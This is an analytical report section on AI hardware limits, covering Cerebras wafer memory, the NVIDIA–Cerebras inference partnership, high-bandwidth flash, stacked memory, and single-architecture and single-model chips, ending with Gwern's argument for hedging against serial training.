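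### How large a model wafers can hold

Data leaves a CS-3, Cerebras's single-wafer system, at 150 GB/s, a sixth of the speed of a Blackwell GPU's NVLink connection. Cerebras therefore puts different layers on different wafers, so that only small vectors travel between them. Each layer has to fit on one wafer, which limits it to 88 billion parameters at 4 bits. A model with 61 layers, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could have at most 5.4 trillion parameters, and a model of that size would leave no room for caches.

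The newer CS-4 contains three wafers, with 132 GB of SRAM in total according to ServeTheHome. Each wafer still holds 44 GB but runs at twice the clock speed, which doubles its bandwidth. Cerebras states that the CS-4 generates more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 50 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, such a model would need at least 569 wafers. Cerebras gives a delay of 2 microseconds between wafers, so one pass through all of them would take at least 1.1 milliseconds. To reach 1,000 tokens per second, the system would have to produce more than one token per pass. The model would also need at least 569 layers, or layers that span several wafers, but Xie and colleagues think the links are still too slow to split layers this way. Cerebras's speed claim is best treated as a projection until someone measures such a model.

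SRAM capacity has also almost stopped growing. Cerebras's second wafer had 40 GB and its third had 44 GB, although the manufacturing process had advanced by a generation. Xie and colleagues report that SRAM hardly shrinks in newer processes. HBM capacity per GPU still rises in most years, so wafers will fall further behind unless Cerebras finds another place to put memory.

### External memory and the NVIDIA partnership

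Ma and Patterson note that both Cerebras and Groq eventually had to add external DRAM. Cerebras offers the CS-3 with 1.5 TB, 12 TB or 1.2 petabytes of external memory. For a trillion-parameter training run with Sandia, a US national laboratory, Cerebras used a 55 TB unit made of ordinary DDR5 memory.

External memory works for training because each weight loaded is used for a large batch, but it is too slow to supply weights for decode. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token, or 16 GB at 4 bits. Moving them onto a CS-3 at 150 GB/s would take 0.11 seconds, which would limit a user to about nine tokens per second. For inference, Cerebras keeps the weights on the wafers and uses a separate server with 6 TB of DDR5 to store idle KV caches.

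On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA and Cerebras announced a multiyear partnership that divides inference between their systems. NVIDIA's GB300 GPU racks handle prefill and then send the KV cache to Cerebras's wafer-scale CS-3 systems, which handle decode. NVIDIA's Dynamo software coordinates them. The companies said that Cerebras's cloud would offer the service before the end of the year and that deployment in customers' own data centres had begun. Their plans for 2027 include NVIDIA's Rubin racks and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5.

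Cerebras had already made a similar agreement with AMD in July (AMD, 2026). In *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, a post on the company's blog, Talpade (2026) writes that this version is in production and delivers five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed. Some gain is plausible because wafers are poorly suited to prefill. A single Rubin GPU performs 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 4 bits, more than twice the wafer's 16-bit speed.

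The drawback is that buyers have to choose the ratio of prefill to decode hardware when they order it. Xie and colleagues point out that the ratio they need has kept changing. Reasoning models increased the amount of decode, and then coding agents reduced the amount of prefill by reusing cached prompts. A provider with only GPUs can switch them between the two tasks.

Dividing the work this way does not allow larger models, because decode still needs all the weights on the wafers. Cerebras says it supports another arrangement, which runs attention on GPUs and the feed-forward blocks on wafers. The caches can then stay in HBM, but the feed-forward blocks hold most of the parameters, so the number of wafers still limits model size.

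NVIDIA is also investing in its own SRAM chips. In December 2025 it licensed Groq's technology and hired its staff in a deal that Xie and colleagues value at $20 billion or more. According to *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破* (杨, 2026), security companies including CrowdStrike and Cisco now use NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX system to speed up security models, including some that monitor AI agents.

### High-bandwidth flash

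Flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, is much denser than DRAM but normally far slower. High-bandwidth flash, which SanDisk proposed and SK Hynix later helped to develop, stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM dies. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, a stack holds 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for HBM4, and has the same bandwidth of 1,638 GB/s. One stack could hold a trillion parameters at 4 bits each, which would take 11 stacks of HBM4 or 12 Cerebras wafers.

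A dense model gains little from this. If it filled the flash, each pass would take 0.31 seconds, and a user would get about three tokens per second. Nesov's forecast of model sizes allows 37.5 milliseconds per pass. In that time the chip can read 61 GB from the flash, so a dense model could be only 28% larger than one that fills an HBM4 stack.

A mixture-of-experts model that serves one user gains much more, because the chip reads only the active parameters. With a sparsity ratio of about 11, the chip reads as many bytes per token for a model that fills the flash as for a dense model that fills the HBM. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have ratios above 30.

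Large batches remove most of this advantage because their tokens together use nearly every expert. The table assumes a model that fills one flash stack and uses 8 of 256 experts per token, chosen at random. It excludes caches and the layers that every token uses.

| Users in the batch | Experts read | Time per step (ms) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
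| 1 | 3% | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 27% | 85 | 12 | 120 |
| 32 | 64% | 200 | 5 | 160 |
| 100 | 96% | 300 | 3 | 330 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 313 | 3 | 3,200 |

Serving 32 users instead of one raises total output by only 60%. Total output grows in proportion to the batch only once the batch uses all the experts, and by then each user waits a third of a second per token. Eleven HBM4 stacks could serve the batch of 100 about 11 times as fast. As with HBM, adding more stacks and enlarging the model to fill them would not help.

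High-bandwidth flash therefore suits very sparse models with few simultaneous users, and bulk jobs where nobody is waiting. It would not raise Nesov's ceilings for popular services, because those ceilings depend on bandwidth. A provider could try to keep the experts used most often in HBM and the rest in flash, but developers train routers to spread tokens evenly, so few experts are rarely used. Ma and Patterson leave open which mix of the two memories is best.

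Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so the KV cache, which changes with every token, has to stay in DRAM. Ma and Patterson suggest using flash for weights and for reference material that changes slowly, such as a database of code. A flash stack uses up to 80 watts, twice as much as HBM4 for the same bandwidth. Each read takes microseconds to start, but over 61 layers this delay should add less than a millisecond per token if the software fetches large blocks.

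### Stacking memory and logic

Stacking memory and processor allows connections across the whole surface, not just along the processor's edges. Ma and Patterson describe two versions. Putting arithmetic units in the base die of an HBM stack leaves the bandwidth unchanged but cuts the power needed by a factor of two to three. A custom design with more connections can also raise the bandwidth, which would allow larger models at the same speed.

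Heat is the main difficulty, because a stack has less surface for cooling. Decode needs little arithmetic, so designers can run the processor slowly to keep it cool. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on its wafers in the CS-6, two generations after the CS-4. This would ease the wafer's memory capacity limit, but nobody has yet stacked DRAM on a processor that large.

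### Chips for one architecture

The designs described so far can run many kinds of network. Etched, an American start-up, is developing chips that run only transformers. Customers can load new weights at any time, so the company is betting on the architecture rather than on any particular model.

A chip built only for transformers can replace the circuits they do not use with more matrix units. But GPUs already have much of the benefit of specialisation. By Dally's figures, removing the remaining overhead of tensor-core instructions would save only a fifth of the energy they use. Extra matrix units also do not speed up small-batch decode, which is limited by memory bandwidth. They help most with prefill and large batches, so they probably favour large models with many users.

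Transformers have dominated language modelling since soon after 2017, so Etched's bet on them looks fairly safe, but their details have changed a lot. Developers have adopted latent attention, 4-bit numbers and hybrids with recurrent layers, and a chip with circuits for only one kind of attention could become obsolete even if transformers remained standard. GPUs are also improving. If their speed per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, a specialised chip that starts out twice as cost-effective will lose its lead in 1.7 years unless its maker releases a better one.

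### Chips for one model

The start-up Taalas builds the weights of a single model into a chip's circuits. This removes the main bottleneck in small-batch decode, reading weights from memory, but the chip still needs ordinary memory for the KV cache.

Building a model's weights into the chip favours small models, because every weight takes up silicon whether or not the current token uses it. A dense model uses all of its circuits for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model with a sparsity ratio of 30 would leave most of them idle when serving one user.

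Taalas is betting that customers will want the same model for long enough to recover the cost of the chip. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the price of achieving a given score on difficult science questions fell by a factor of 4.6 a year among the most cost-effective open-weight models. At that rate, a fixed-weight chip that cost a tenth as much to run as a GPU would lose its advantage 18 months after its designers froze the weights. If manufacturing took six of those months, the customer would have one year of cheaper tokens. The chip could stay useful for longer in a product that needs only a fixed level of ability, such as a device that transcribes speech.

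### Hedging against serial training

Gwern's essay *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* considers a different risk, that the best way to train models could change. Developers are spending tens of billions of dollars on GPU clusters, which work well only if many chips can train one model in parallel. Gwern asks what would happen if training came to depend on a long series of small steps, each needing the result of the one before.

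He suggests several ways this could happen. Researchers might find an architecture that, like the LSTM, cannot process all positions at once, or a training algorithm that learns more from each example but is hard to split across chips. They might also learn to choose training examples so well that large batches become wasteful. A single run might then use only a few dozen or a hundred GPUs, and adding more would slow it down.

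The developer with the fastest individual chip would then have a huge lead. In Gwern's example, a step takes 1 millisecond on a specialised chip and 50 milliseconds on a GPU, so a run that takes half a year on the specialised chip would take 25 years on the GPU. He thinks Cerebras's wafer is the best candidate, since Groq's chips cannot train models. He gives the scenario a probability below 25% and recommends a small hedge. A company spending over $100 billion on GPUs might spend about $100 million on Cerebras hardware and options to buy more.

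Limited memory capacity weakens the case for wafers here too. Training takes about 18 bytes per parameter with a typical optimizer, so one wafer could train a model with 2.4 billion parameters without external memory. A trillion-parameter model would need 410 wafers, and in strictly serial training nearly all of them would be idle at any moment. The speed advantage might also be much smaller than fifty-fold. If it were 6.7-fold, as Cerebras showed in decode, the rival's run would take a little over three years instead of 25.

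The case for specialising now is that it pays off every year that transformers remain standard, while the hedge may never pay off. Gwern gives no time limit for his 25% estimate. If it covered ten years, the chance of a switch during any two years would be about 6%, so a buyer whose specialised chips pay for themselves in two years would be taking only a small risk. Inference chips might also remain useful after a switch to serial training, because the resulting model might still be a transformer.

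The two strategies are compatible, since Gwern's hedge would cost about a thousandth of the GPU budget. The hedge has probably become more expensive since he wrote, when Cerebras was worth about $4 billion. By May 2026 the company had a backlog of $24.6 billion, nearly all of it from OpenAI. OpenAI is buying this capacity for fast inference, but the same wafers can train models, so the purchase also gives it part of Gwern's hedge.
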